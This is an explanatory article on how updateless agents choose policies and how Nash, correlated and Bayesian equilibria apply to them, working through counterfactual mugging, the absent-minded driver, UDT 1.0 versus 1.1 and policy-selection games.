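# Game theory among updateless agents: Nash equilibrium and its alternatives

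## What is an updateless agent, and what is a Nash equilibrium?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know how things will turn out. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first described online in 2009, is a proposal in this field about how a single agent should use its observations. Game theory studies what happens when several agents choose and each one's result depends on what the others do. Nash equilibrium has been its standard account of a stable outcome since John Nash defined it in 1950. When several updateless agents with different aims share a world, both ideas apply, and it is surprisingly hard to say what the agents would do.

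### Choosing a policy before observing

Take one agent first. It starts with a prior, an assignment of probabilities to the ways the world might be, made before the agent has seen anything that bears on its problem. It then observes something and acts. Its utility is a number for how much it values an outcome, and the expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. (Sums of money stand for utility in what follows: the agent wants dollars, and wants each dollar as much as the last.)

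The textbook agent is an updating agent. It conditions its prior on the observation, which means striking out the possibilities that the observation excludes and rescaling the rest, and then picks the act that looks best by the revised probabilities. An updateless agent works in a different order. It compares policies, where a policy is a complete rule that assigns an act (or a probability distribution over acts) to every observation the agent might make. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, and only then looks up what that policy prescribes for the thing it has in fact observed. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity to maximise as

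EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where f is a policy, E runs over the possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. No observation appears anywhere in the formula. Judgements of this kind, made from the prior, are called *ex ante*.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence, because the policy it chooses can give different answers after different observations. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answers. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn. An updating agent would give the same answers.

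This agreement is the normal case. The ex ante value of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation, weighted by its probability. If each term depends only on what the agent does after that observation, the agent maximises the sum by maximising each term separately, which is what updating amounts to. Ordinary Bayesian statistics has this structure because the data do not depend on the statistician's plans, and *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) notes that the advance plan and the later choice agree there in any decision problem.

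The arithmetic fails when what happens after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, from Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being that is very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails.

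For an updating agent there is little to discuss. The coin shows tails, the $10,000 is out of reach, and the choice is between losing $100 and losing nothing. It keeps its money. The updateless agent compares two policies from before the toss:

- pay after tails: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950
- refuse after tails: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

It therefore pays, although it knows that the coin came up tails and that it will gain nothing by paying. Nesov stipulates that the agent had no chance to sign a contract in advance and will never meet Omega again.

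Paying can still be the best policy if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. In Dai's treatment of the problem, paying is best if it makes the favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. Paying costs $100 in half of the cases. In the other half, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of receiving $10,000 is also worth $100, so the policy of paying is better if it raises that chance by more than one point.

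The prior, on the other hand, matters a great deal. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents that would have refused Omega. If the prior probability is p for No-mega and 1 − p for Omega, the paying policy is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) and the refusing policy 10,000 × p, so refusing is better once p exceeds about a third. Another commenter objected that anyone who has actually met Omega has little reason to take No-mega seriously. But an updateless agent chooses using the prior probabilities of Omega and No-mega, even if different probabilities seem right after the meeting.

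Followers of the two leading decision theories in philosophy also refuse to pay after tails, as the updating agent does. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2017) defines evidential decision theory as recommending the act that would be the best indication of a good outcome, and causal decision theory as recommending the act that tends to bring about a good outcome. Both theories recommend refusing because, after tails, paying neither indicates nor causes anything good.

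Yet both would have signed up earlier. According to LessWrong, the forum where Dai and Nesov published, an evidential agent agrees to pay if someone asks it at any point before it learns how the coin fell. A causal agent agrees only if the question comes before Omega has made its model of the agent, because only then does the model lie downstream of the agent's decision. Asked after the modelling but before the toss, it already refuses. (An agent of either kind may also pay if it suspects that it is itself the simulation in Omega's head, which is a different reason from the updateless one.)

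People disagree about what to make of this reversal. Those who favour choosing policies say that if committing to an act in advance is rational, then so is acting as if one had committed. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) adds that an agent that picks policies can always choose the policy of conditioning on everything it sees, whereas an agent that conditions cannot always imitate the best policy. Others say that a plan can be worth making but not worth carrying out. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) reports that some causal decision theorists accept this and hold that changing one's mind in such cases is rational.

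Intuition is a poor way to choose between them, because it changes with the story. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Derek Parfit's case of a traveller dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will rescue him only if he will pay her $1,000 after they reach the city, and death is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. If her accuracy is the same for honest and dishonest travellers, the policy of paying has an expected cost of $10,990 (0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000), against $990,000 for the policy of not paying. Many people think the traveller should pay, even though he is already safe by then. Fewer think the agent should pay in the Omega case, where the benefit went to a version of the agent that never existed. An updateless agent treats the two cases the same way. In both, paying is a loss given what the agent now knows, but it is part of the best policy given what the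 agent believed at the start.

Dai's first version of updateless decision theory optimised the act for the observation received, and a 2010 revision, UDT 1.1, optimised the whole policy. Here, "updateless agent" means an agent of the second kind. Under functional decision theory, which Levinstein and Soares call a generalisation of Dai's theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure as if it were settling that output everywhere the procedure is computed, including in a predictor's model of the agent.

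### Best responses and equilibrium

We can ask how updateless agents would treat one another without deciding whether updateless choice is rational. To do so, we need the vocabulary of game theory.

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoffs are utilities. A strategy can be a single act, such as "swerve", or something as elaborate as a full policy. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the most, with the other players' strategies held fixed. In the notation of Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Best Response and Nash Equilibrium*, a set of course slides, player i's strategy a* is a best response to the others' strategies a₋ᵢ if

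uᵢ(a*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) for every strategy a that i could have chosen.

The definition of Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed while each player compares its own. In counterfactual mugging, however, Omega's behaviour changes with the agent's policy, which is why the agent pays.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player could do better by changing only its own. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines it through the idea of "countering". One combination of strategies counters another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself.

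Nash allowed players to randomise. A pure strategy is one definite choice, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, which the player judges by its expected payoff. In a mixed equilibrium, every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability must have the same expected payoff against the other players' strategies. If one had a higher expected payoff, the player would do better by always using it.

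A stable outcome may not be a good one, so game theorists use a separate term, Pareto optimal, for an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. This standard is deliberately weak. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Pareto Optimality*, compare judging a game from outside to maximising revenue without knowing the currency of each player's payoff. Adding up the payoffs would be meaningless, but an outcome that is better for one player and no worse for anyone else is still an improvement.

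### Three games

Three small games are enough to show how stability and quality can come apart. In each table the row player's payoff comes first.

**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even when mixed strategies are allowed. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal, since both players would prefer the 3 they each get from mutual cooperation. The argument for defecting holds the other player's choice fixed, an assumption that many decision theorists reject when the two players are copies of one another.

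**Stag Hunt**

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the Stag Hunt, catching a stag takes two hunters, but a hunter can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunts stag three quarters of the time, for an expected payoff of 3. If the other hunter hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p on average and hunting hare earns 3, and these are equal at p = ¾. Both hunters prefer the equilibrium where they both hunt stag, which is the only Pareto optimal one, but a hunter who is less than 75% sure that the other will hunt stag should still hunt hare. Nash pointed out that all equilibria give the players the same payoffs in two-player games of pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not necessarily in other games. The payoffs of the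 Stag Hunt's equilibria are not all the same, so it matters which one the players reach.

**Chicken**

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Two drivers head towards each other. A driver who expects the other to swerve does best to go straight, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3, and one who expects the other to go straight does best to swerve, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. The pure equilibria are therefore the two outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Each driver prefers a different equilibrium, so, unlike players in the Stag Hunt, they cannot settle the choice by agreeing on which is best.

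Chicken has a mixed equilibrium too. Suppose the other driver goes straight with probability q. Swerving has an expected payoff of 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, and going straight has an expected payoff of 4(1 − q). The two are equal at q = ½, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver goes straight half the time. Each has an expected payoff of 2, and they crash in one meeting out of four. Both would get 3 if they both swerved, but that is not an equilibrium, because either could then gain by going straight.

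A shared random device lets them do better. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, the device sends each player a private signal, and no player gains by disobeying its signal as long as the others obey theirs. The simplest version for Chicken is a traffic light that uses a fair coin toss to decide which driver swerves and which goes straight. Each driver's expected payoff is 2½, and nobody crashes.

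The drivers can do better if the device tells each driver only that driver's move. Suppose it chooses with equal probability among three outcomes: both swerve, only the row driver goes straight, or only the column driver goes straight. A driver told to go straight knows that the other has been told to swerve, so it does best by obeying. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Obeying earns ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, and disobeying earns ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, so the driver gains nothing by disobeying. Each driver expects (3 + 4 + 1)/3 = 8/3, and no correlated equilibrium of this game gives both of them more. The scheme works only because a driver told to swerve doesn't know what the other was told. If it knew that the other was swerving too, it would go straight.

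Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' signals are independent. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, argued that correlated equilibrium is the natural concept for players who reason with probabilities. If the players share a prior and differ only in their information, and it is common knowledge that they all maximise expected utility, the outcome must be a correlated equilibrium. On this account, a player's mixed strategy describes the other players' uncertainty about that player's choice, so no one has to toss coins.

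Aumann's players update on their signals, but a rule that assigns an action to each signal is already a policy. In Chicken with the private device, updating and updateless drivers would rate that policy the same, as long as neither the device nor the other driver responds to the policy itself.

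## When do several updateless agents still face one shared problem?

A common-payoff game, where all players assign the same utility to every outcome, is easier for its players than Chicken, where each driver prefers a different equilibrium. If the players also share a prior, they calculate the same expected utility for each combination of policies, one policy per player, so they agree on which combination is best.

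In a common-payoff game, the best combination of policies is always a Nash equilibrium. If a player could gain by changing only its own policy, the change would raise the utility all the players share, so the combination would not have been the best. Slepnev (2018) concluded in *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* that an agent in such a game can adopt updateless decision theory (UDT) on its own initiative, because "everyone uses UDT" is an equilibrium and gives everyone the most they could get.

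An equilibrium may not be the best joint plan, even when the players have identical payoffs. Slepnev describes a game in which Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. Each wins $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both pressing button 1 is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone loses $100, but each player wins half as much as in the equilibrium where both press button 2. A single forgetful person can get stuck in the same way. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe someone who makes two moves and has forgotten the first by the time he makes the second. He may be unable to improve a bad plan by changing either move alone, although changing both would help.

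A commenter's objection weakens Slepnev's conclusion a little. The commenter argued that if the other players have for some reason settled on the worse action, it is a mistake to play the better one alone. An agent in a common-payoff game is justified in assuming that the others follow UDT, on this view, but it still has to make that assumption. Slepnev accepted the correction and admitted that he kept changing his mind about the idea.

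Slepnev wanted a version of UDT that people could use. In most formulations, the agent asks what would follow if its own algorithm gave a certain output. To apply that among other people, one would have to prove detailed theorems about their minds. Slepnev instead proposes following the simplest Nash equilibrium that maximises everyone's expected utility, however one's beliefs change during the game. The other players can think quite differently, as long as they are rational enough and have no reason to cheat.

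### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai's own revision of UDT came from a common-payoff problem. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy then picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they pick different options, and nothing otherwise.

Write S for the agent's algorithm and S(1) for its output when the input is "1". After an observation o, the two versions of the theory work as follows:

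- UDT 1.0 picks the act a with the highest expected utility, given that S(o) = a.
- UDT 1.1 picks the policy f with the highest expected utility, given that S = f, and then does f(o).

Neither conditions on o as a fact about the world, so both are updateless.

Under UDT 1.0, copy 1 has to know what S(1) = A implies about S(2) to evaluate option A. If it implies that the other copy also picks A, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies that the other copy picks B, and both options look worthless. If it implies that the other copy picks B, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies that the other copy picks A. Both options then look like they will earn $10, so the agent might as well pick A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

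UDT 1.1 compares complete policies:

| Output after "1" | Output after "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, for example by taking the policy that comes first in a list. Under that policy, one copy outputs A and the other B. Tossing fair coins would be worse, because the copies' outputs would differ only half the time.

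An agent using UDT 1.0 would also succeed if it happened to believe that answering A earns the money after "1" and loses it after "2". But the problem gives no reason to believe this rather than the reverse, and a designer who builds in these beliefs has solved the problem for the agent.

The tie-breaker works because the copies share a program. If the agents were two different programs with the same goals, and Omega labelled them ♠ and ♣ instead, one might list the spade first and the other the club. They would agree on which two policies are best but could still choose different ones.

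Slepnev points out that UDT 1.0 has trouble even without a tie. If both copies prefer the outcome A–B to B–A, copy 1 still can't work out what its answer is worth without knowing how S responds to "2". In an example from LessWrong, the agent doesn't even need to give different answers. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. With an unlucky prior, an agent using UDT 1.0 may expect its counterpart to take $10 and therefore take $10 too. An agent using UDT 1.1 always takes $20, because "take $20 whatever the coin shows" is the best policy.

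### The absent-minded driver

The players in a common-payoff game may also be the same person at different times. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the standard example, in which a driver sitting in a bar plans his trip home. The second exit on the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He is absent-minded, so when he reaches an exit he cannot tell whether he has already passed one.

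In situations like this, a player loses information it once had, which is called imperfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation by Isbell, in which the "player" is an organisation whose agents have the same interests and act at different times. Modern work on team games uses the same idea. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that a team whose members cannot communicate is equivalent to a single player with imperfect recall.

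Since the intersections look alike, the driver's policy is a single number p, the probability that he continues when he reaches one. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p). He ends up in the motel if he continues twice, which has probability p². His expected utility is

4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the policy is worth 4/3. Without randomising, the driver's best policy is to always continue, which is worth 1. He needs to randomise because it is his only way of acting differently at the two intersections. Someone who always notices when he passes through the same situation again has no strict need to randomise.

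An updateless driver chooses p = 2/3 in the bar and later acts on it. Dai (2009), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, represents this with a program that receives a random string at each intersection and exits on a third of the possible strings. The calculation doesn't use the probability of being at the first intersection. Dai thought this was a weakness as well as a convenience, since a driver at an intersection ought to have some opinion about where he is.

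An updating driver needs that opinion, and it seems to make him want to abandon his own plan. Suppose he plans always to continue. At an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so he would like to exit, which has an expected utility of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, compared with 1 if he follows his plan. Yet he knew all along that he would reach an intersection, and his preferences haven't changed.

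The driver still has this problem if he randomises. With p = 2/3, he reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, which suggests that he is at the first with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5. If he now chooses a new p for the rest of the trip, the best choice is 1/3, half of what he planned. The only plan he would not revise in this way is p = 4/9. Its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he expects from p = 2/3.

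A commenter on Dai's post traced the error to double counting. On a trip that passes both intersections, the driver makes two decisions but receives one payoff. If he imagines changing p at both intersections and averages over where he might be, he counts that payoff twice, once at each intersection.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argued that the considerations in the bar and on the road do differ but lead to no inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein, who discussed the matter with Aumann, also describe a way of avoiding the conflict. At an intersection, the driver should consider changing only what he does now, and assume that he will follow the original plan if he has to choose again. Under the plan p = 2/3, a driver who continues from the first intersection can expect ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2. His options are therefore worth:

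- exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

The reason this works is easier to see if we replace the probabilities 3/5 and 2/5 with the frequencies behind them. For a general p, the driver reaches the first intersection once per trip and the second p times on average. Exiting scores 1 × 0 + p × 4 = 4p. Continuing scores 1 × (p + 4(1 − p)) + p × 1 = 4 − 2p. The difference is 4 − 6p, which is the slope of the curve the driver used in the bar. On the road, he prefers continuing whenever a slightly higher p would have made a better plan, and he is indifferent when the plan is already the best.

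This result is less obvious than the one about common-payoff games. Alice and Bob can each choose their own policy, but the driver must use the same policy at both intersections. Continuing at the first and exiting at the second would earn 4, but no policy makes him do that reliably. If he cannot randomise, the result is false. Dai notes that always continuing is then the best plan but fails the test on the road. With p = 1, exiting scores 4 and continuing scores 2, so the driver would rather exit.

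### Locally and globally optimal policies

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor 2016) states the result for a large class of problems. CDT is causal decision theory. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), an agent unsure which situation it is in weights each possible situation by how often it expects that situation to occur. In a memoryless Cartesian environment, the world passes through a series of states, and in each state the agent sees an observation and acts on that observation alone.

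For a given policy, let N(s) be the expected number of visits to state s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking act a once in state s and following the policy from then on. Taylor calls a policy locally optimal if, after each observation, every act that it sometimes takes maximises

Σ N(s) · Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the states in which the agent sees that observation. This is the test that the driver applied on the road.

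Taylor's theorem is that every policy with the highest *ex ante* expected utility is locally optimal. To see why, suppose that a policy sometimes takes act b after an observation, although act a has a higher score. Move a small amount of probability ε from b to a. To a first approximation, the agent's *ex ante* expected utility rises by

ε · Σ N(s) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

The effects of deviating more than once on the same run are of order ε², so they are negligible when ε is small. The change therefore improves the policy, so the original policy was not the best. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved a version of this theorem for decision problems with imperfect recall. Taylor connects it to UDT, and the framework also covers counterfactual mugging if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent.

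A locally optimal policy can still be a bad one. Dai gave an example in a comment on Demski (2019), *CDT=EDT=UDT*. The highway is the same as before, but the first exit is worth 1, the second exit 0 and the end of the road 2. The driver should always continue. But if his policy is always to exit, he knows he is at the first intersection, since he never gets any further. If he continues just this once, his later self will exit at the second intersection and he will get 0, so he exits and gets 1.

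The policy's expected utility is 1 − p + 2p², with a slope of 4p − 1. At p = 0 the slope is negative, so a small increase in p makes things worse, even though a large one would make them better. The policy p = 1/4, where the slope is zero, also passes the test, although it is worth only 7/8, the lowest value on the curve. So the best plan (worth 2), always exiting (worth 1) and the worst plan are all locally optimal.

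Dai thought it plainly crazy for a driver to keep exiting on these grounds. UDT 1.0 already avoids the mistake, because changing the output for "I'm at an intersection" changes what the driver does at both intersections. An evidential reasoner can avoid it too, by treating a choice here as evidence of the same choice at the other intersection. To avoid double counting, it needs different beliefs about where it is. It divides the probability of each possible trip equally among the intersections on that trip, instead of adding up visits. In the comments on Demski's post, Caspar Oesterheld showed that this recovers exactly 4p − 3p² for the original driver.

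Demski originally treated the causal method, the evidential method and UDT 1.0 as equivalent, but corrected the post after Dai's comment. Dai ranked the causal method weakest because it cannot coordinate even instances of an agent that see the same thing. The evidential method can coordinate those instances, but not ones that see different things. UDT 1.0 can probably coordinate instances that see different things in some cases, while other cases seem to need UDT 1.1.

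*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this. In any finite problem of this kind, the expected utility of a policy is a polynomial in its probabilities, as it is for the driver. The *ex ante* best policies are the polynomial's global maxima. Evidential equilibria are the policies that can't be improved by changing what they do after a single observation, and causal equilibria are the policies that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum. Finding a global maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP.

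The difficulty also appears in practice. In Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 experiments on 61 generated problems, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum converged only on tiny ones. Methods that look only for causal equilibria worked on much larger problems, and some regularly found better equilibria than others. Agents with a single shared goal may therefore fall short of their best policy because they cannot find it. Such a policy always exists, whereas players with imperfect recall and different goals may have no Nash equilibrium, as *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) notes.

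Taylor's theorem also assumes that the agent's policy affects things only through exact copies of the agent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) asked how far this assumption can be relaxed in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. They start from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000. A causal reasoner normally takes both. But if it gives probability ½ to being a simulation run by the predictor, leaving the $1,000 is better by $499,500, which is half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000. Cooper and colleagues found that beliefs of this sort can make the best policy acceptable to a causal reasoner whenever the predictor's response varies smoothly with the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. If the response jumps,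 in some cases no reasonable beliefs can do this.

### Does UDT 1.1 select an equilibrium?

If UDT 1.1 leads to the best of several equilibria in a common-payoff game, it is natural to call it a method of equilibrium selection. Demski did so in the comments on Slepnev's post, but Slepnev disagreed. He saw UDT 1.1 as a fix for how UDT 1.0 handles observations, and used two button games to separate that problem from equilibrium selection.

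One is the game with prizes of $100 and $200, which has more than one equilibrium, but Slepnev argued that UDT 1.0 can solve it. In the other, an experimenter tells Alice and Bob separately which button to press, and their instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. Obeying is better whatever the other player does, so there is only one equilibrium, but Slepnev held that UDT 1.0 cannot reach it.

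Demski was puzzled by both claims. Pressing button 2 in the $200 game is right only if Alice expects Bob to press it too, and Demski saw nothing in UDT 1.0 that guarantees she will expect this. In the obedience game, an agent would surely obey unless it thought that obeying made the other player less likely to obey.

Demski and Slepnev had different versions of UDT 1.0 in mind. Demski's agent has probabilistic beliefs about how its choice correlates with other choices, while Slepnev's acts only on what it can prove. After an observation, Slepnev's agent looks for theorems of the form "if all my instances that see this observation do a, the utility is u". In the $200 game, Alice and Bob see the same thing, so the agent can prove that if all such instances press button 2, each wins $200. In the obedience game, suppose the experimenter tells Alice to press button 1. She can't prove that if everyone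 with that instruction obeys, the prize is $500, because Bob may have a different instruction, and then the premise doesn't cover him. An agent using UDT 1.1 considers the policy "obey, whatever the instruction" and can prove that it earns $500.

Slepnev is right that UDT 1.1 makes more equilibria reachable for agents that rely on proofs, but Demski's description better fits agents that rely on beliefs. Such an agent in LessWrong's coin example might choose $10 because it expects its counterpart to do the same, and UDT 1.1 moves it from a worse equilibrium to a better one. Slepnev conceded that the distinction might blur once someone formalises how such agents reason about mathematics they cannot prove.

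UDT 1.1 can pick out an equilibrium only if the players agree on what "best" means. Slepnev thought this condition could be relaxed slightly to include games in which a group of players can jointly secure the highest expected utility possible for each of them. The Stag Hunt qualifies, since both hunters get their maximum of 4 by hunting stag. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not, because each player's favourite outcome is the other's worst. Slepnev was uneasy about excluding even the symmetric version, but decided that it belongs to bargaining, since its players need some protection against cheating. In a common-payoff game, nobody gains by cheating.

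### Clones who learn their roles later

Selfish agents can sometimes share a problem too, if they choose their policy early enough. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* (2025) describes a deterministic agent that someone clones and sets to play against its clone. One of the two, at random, becomes a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role, cannot communicate and cares only about its own payoff. The inmate's payoff comes first:

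| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

Once the players know their roles, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly better payoffs for the guard. Agents that update on their role and treat the other's choice as fixed therefore both defect, which gives the guard 0 and the other player −1.

Before the roles are known, each clone has an even chance of either. If both follow the same policy, each expects the average of the two payoffs in the corresponding cell:

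| Policy | Expected payoff to each clone |
|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | 3.5 |
| Cooperate only as guard | 0.5 |
| Cooperate only as inmate | 0.5 |
| Defect in both roles | −0.5 |

The clones now rank the four policies identically, although neither cares about the other. An updateless clone picks the first and sticks to it after learning its role.

The post's main target was functional decision theory (FDT), which many people treat as interchangeable with UDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal definition, an FDT agent varies its procedure's output only for the observations it has actually made. The guard and the inmate have made different observations, and a function can return "defect" for one and "cooperate" for the other, so neither output depends on the other. Each agent therefore treats the other's choice as independent of its own and defects. An agent that knew in advance it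 would face this game would not want to be an FDT agent, which is awkward for a theory whose proponents criticise causal decision theory on the same grounds.

According to the post, an FDT agent treats its clone's output as unaffected by its own, even if both outputs depend on a shared computation. When the agent considers a possible output, it sets that output directly and cuts its connection to whatever normally produces it. The shared computation therefore stays the same under the supposition, and so does the other clone's output.

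A commenter called Menotim replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the problem. In a footnote, they explain that their preferred version of FDT evaluates policies instead of acts, and that this matters in some dilemmas with several agents, though not in any that their paper discusses. An agent using that version considers a whole policy, which settles what it does both as guard and as inmate, so it cooperates. The post's author agreed, added a correction and regretted that the paper had not used the better definition throughout. The criticism still applies to the version that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote out in full. That version has the same fault that Dai found in UDT 1.0, and the same change fixes it.

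The clones' interests, though, coincide only because they run the same program, so a change in one is a change in both, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins. If they chose their policies separately, optimising the policy would not be enough. One clone could switch to defecting in both roles while the other kept cooperating, which would raise its expected payoff from 3.5 to 5.5 and lower the other's to −4.5, so mutual cooperation would not be a Nash equilibrium. In Alice and Bob's games, by contrast, a player who departs from the best combination hurts itself as well as the other.

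## How does choosing a policy become a game when goals differ?

Alice and Bob could each work out the best combination of policies alone, because they agreed on how good each combination was. The drivers in Chicken rank the combinations differently, so they cannot do this. An updateless driver still wants the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior, but it cannot calculate that utility without some belief about the other driver's policy.

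### The policy-selection game

We can describe this situation as a game by treating a whole policy as one move. The policy-selection game consists of:

- players 1 to n
- for each player i, a set Oᵢ of observations and a set Aᵢ of acts
- for each player i, a set Πᵢ of policies, each of which assigns an act in Aᵢ (or a probability distribution over acts) to every observation in Oᵢ
- a set of possible states of the world, which determine what each player observes, and a prior Pᵢ over those states for each player
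- a utility function uᵢ for each player.

A profile π = (π₁, …, πₙ) contains one policy for each player. Player i's payoff from a profile is its *ex ante* expected utility,

EUᵢ(π) = Σ Pᵢ(s) · uᵢ(s, π),

where s runs over the states and uᵢ(s, π) is the utility that i can expect in state s if everyone follows π. A profile π* is a Nash equilibrium in policies if, for every player i and every policy πᵢ in Πᵢ,

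EUᵢ(πᵢ*, π*₋ᵢ) ≥ EUᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ).

This is Nash's definition with policies in place of strategies. The same condition is standard in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn policies by trial and error. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives it in nearly this form.

For an example, take Chicken again and suppose that the row driver's car may be armoured. Both drivers give this a prior probability of ¼. In an armoured car, she gets 2 from a crash instead of 0. She can see which car she has, but the column driver cannot. She therefore has four deterministic policies, and he has two. Each cell averages over the two kinds of car, with the row driver's payoff first:

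| Row driver's policy | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Go straight only if armoured | 3.25, 2.5 | 1.25, 3 |
| Go straight only if ordinary | 3.75, 1.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Always go straight | 4, 1 | 0.5, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in deterministic policies. In one, she always goes straight and he swerves. In the other, he goes straight and she does so only if her car is armoured. Each driver prefers a different equilibrium, as in ordinary Chicken, so the conflict remains but now arises earlier, when they choose their policies.

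The definition gives each player its own prior. In the equilibrium where the column driver goes straight, only his prior matters, because the row driver can see whether her car is armoured. If he thought it more likely than not that her car was armoured, he would rather swerve. Demski, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), argues that we have no good reason to expect updateless agents to share a prior. People's beliefs are similar because they have all learned from the same world for a long time, whereas an updateless agent chooses using beliefs that exclude what it has learned.

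### Choosing before or after observing

Game theorists used this structure long before updateless decision theory. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I* (Harsanyi, 1967) analyses games whose players don't know one another's payoffs, such as two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Each firm's price depends on what it believes about the other's costs, what it believes the other believes about its own, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this infinite regress by adding a lottery at the start of the game that assigns each player a "type", which covers everything the player knows privately. All the players know the lottery's probabilities, but each sees only its own type.

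A "normalized strategy" in Harsanyi's game is a function from a player's possible types to its ordinary strategies, so it is a policy with the player's type as the observation. The game's normal form lists the expected payoffs, calculated before the lottery, for every combination of normalized strategies. This makes the normal form a policy-selection game with a shared prior.

In a Bayesian equilibrium, by contrast, players have already seen their types, and each player's act must be best given its type and the other players' policies. Harsanyi's sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968), shows that every Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery yields a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa.

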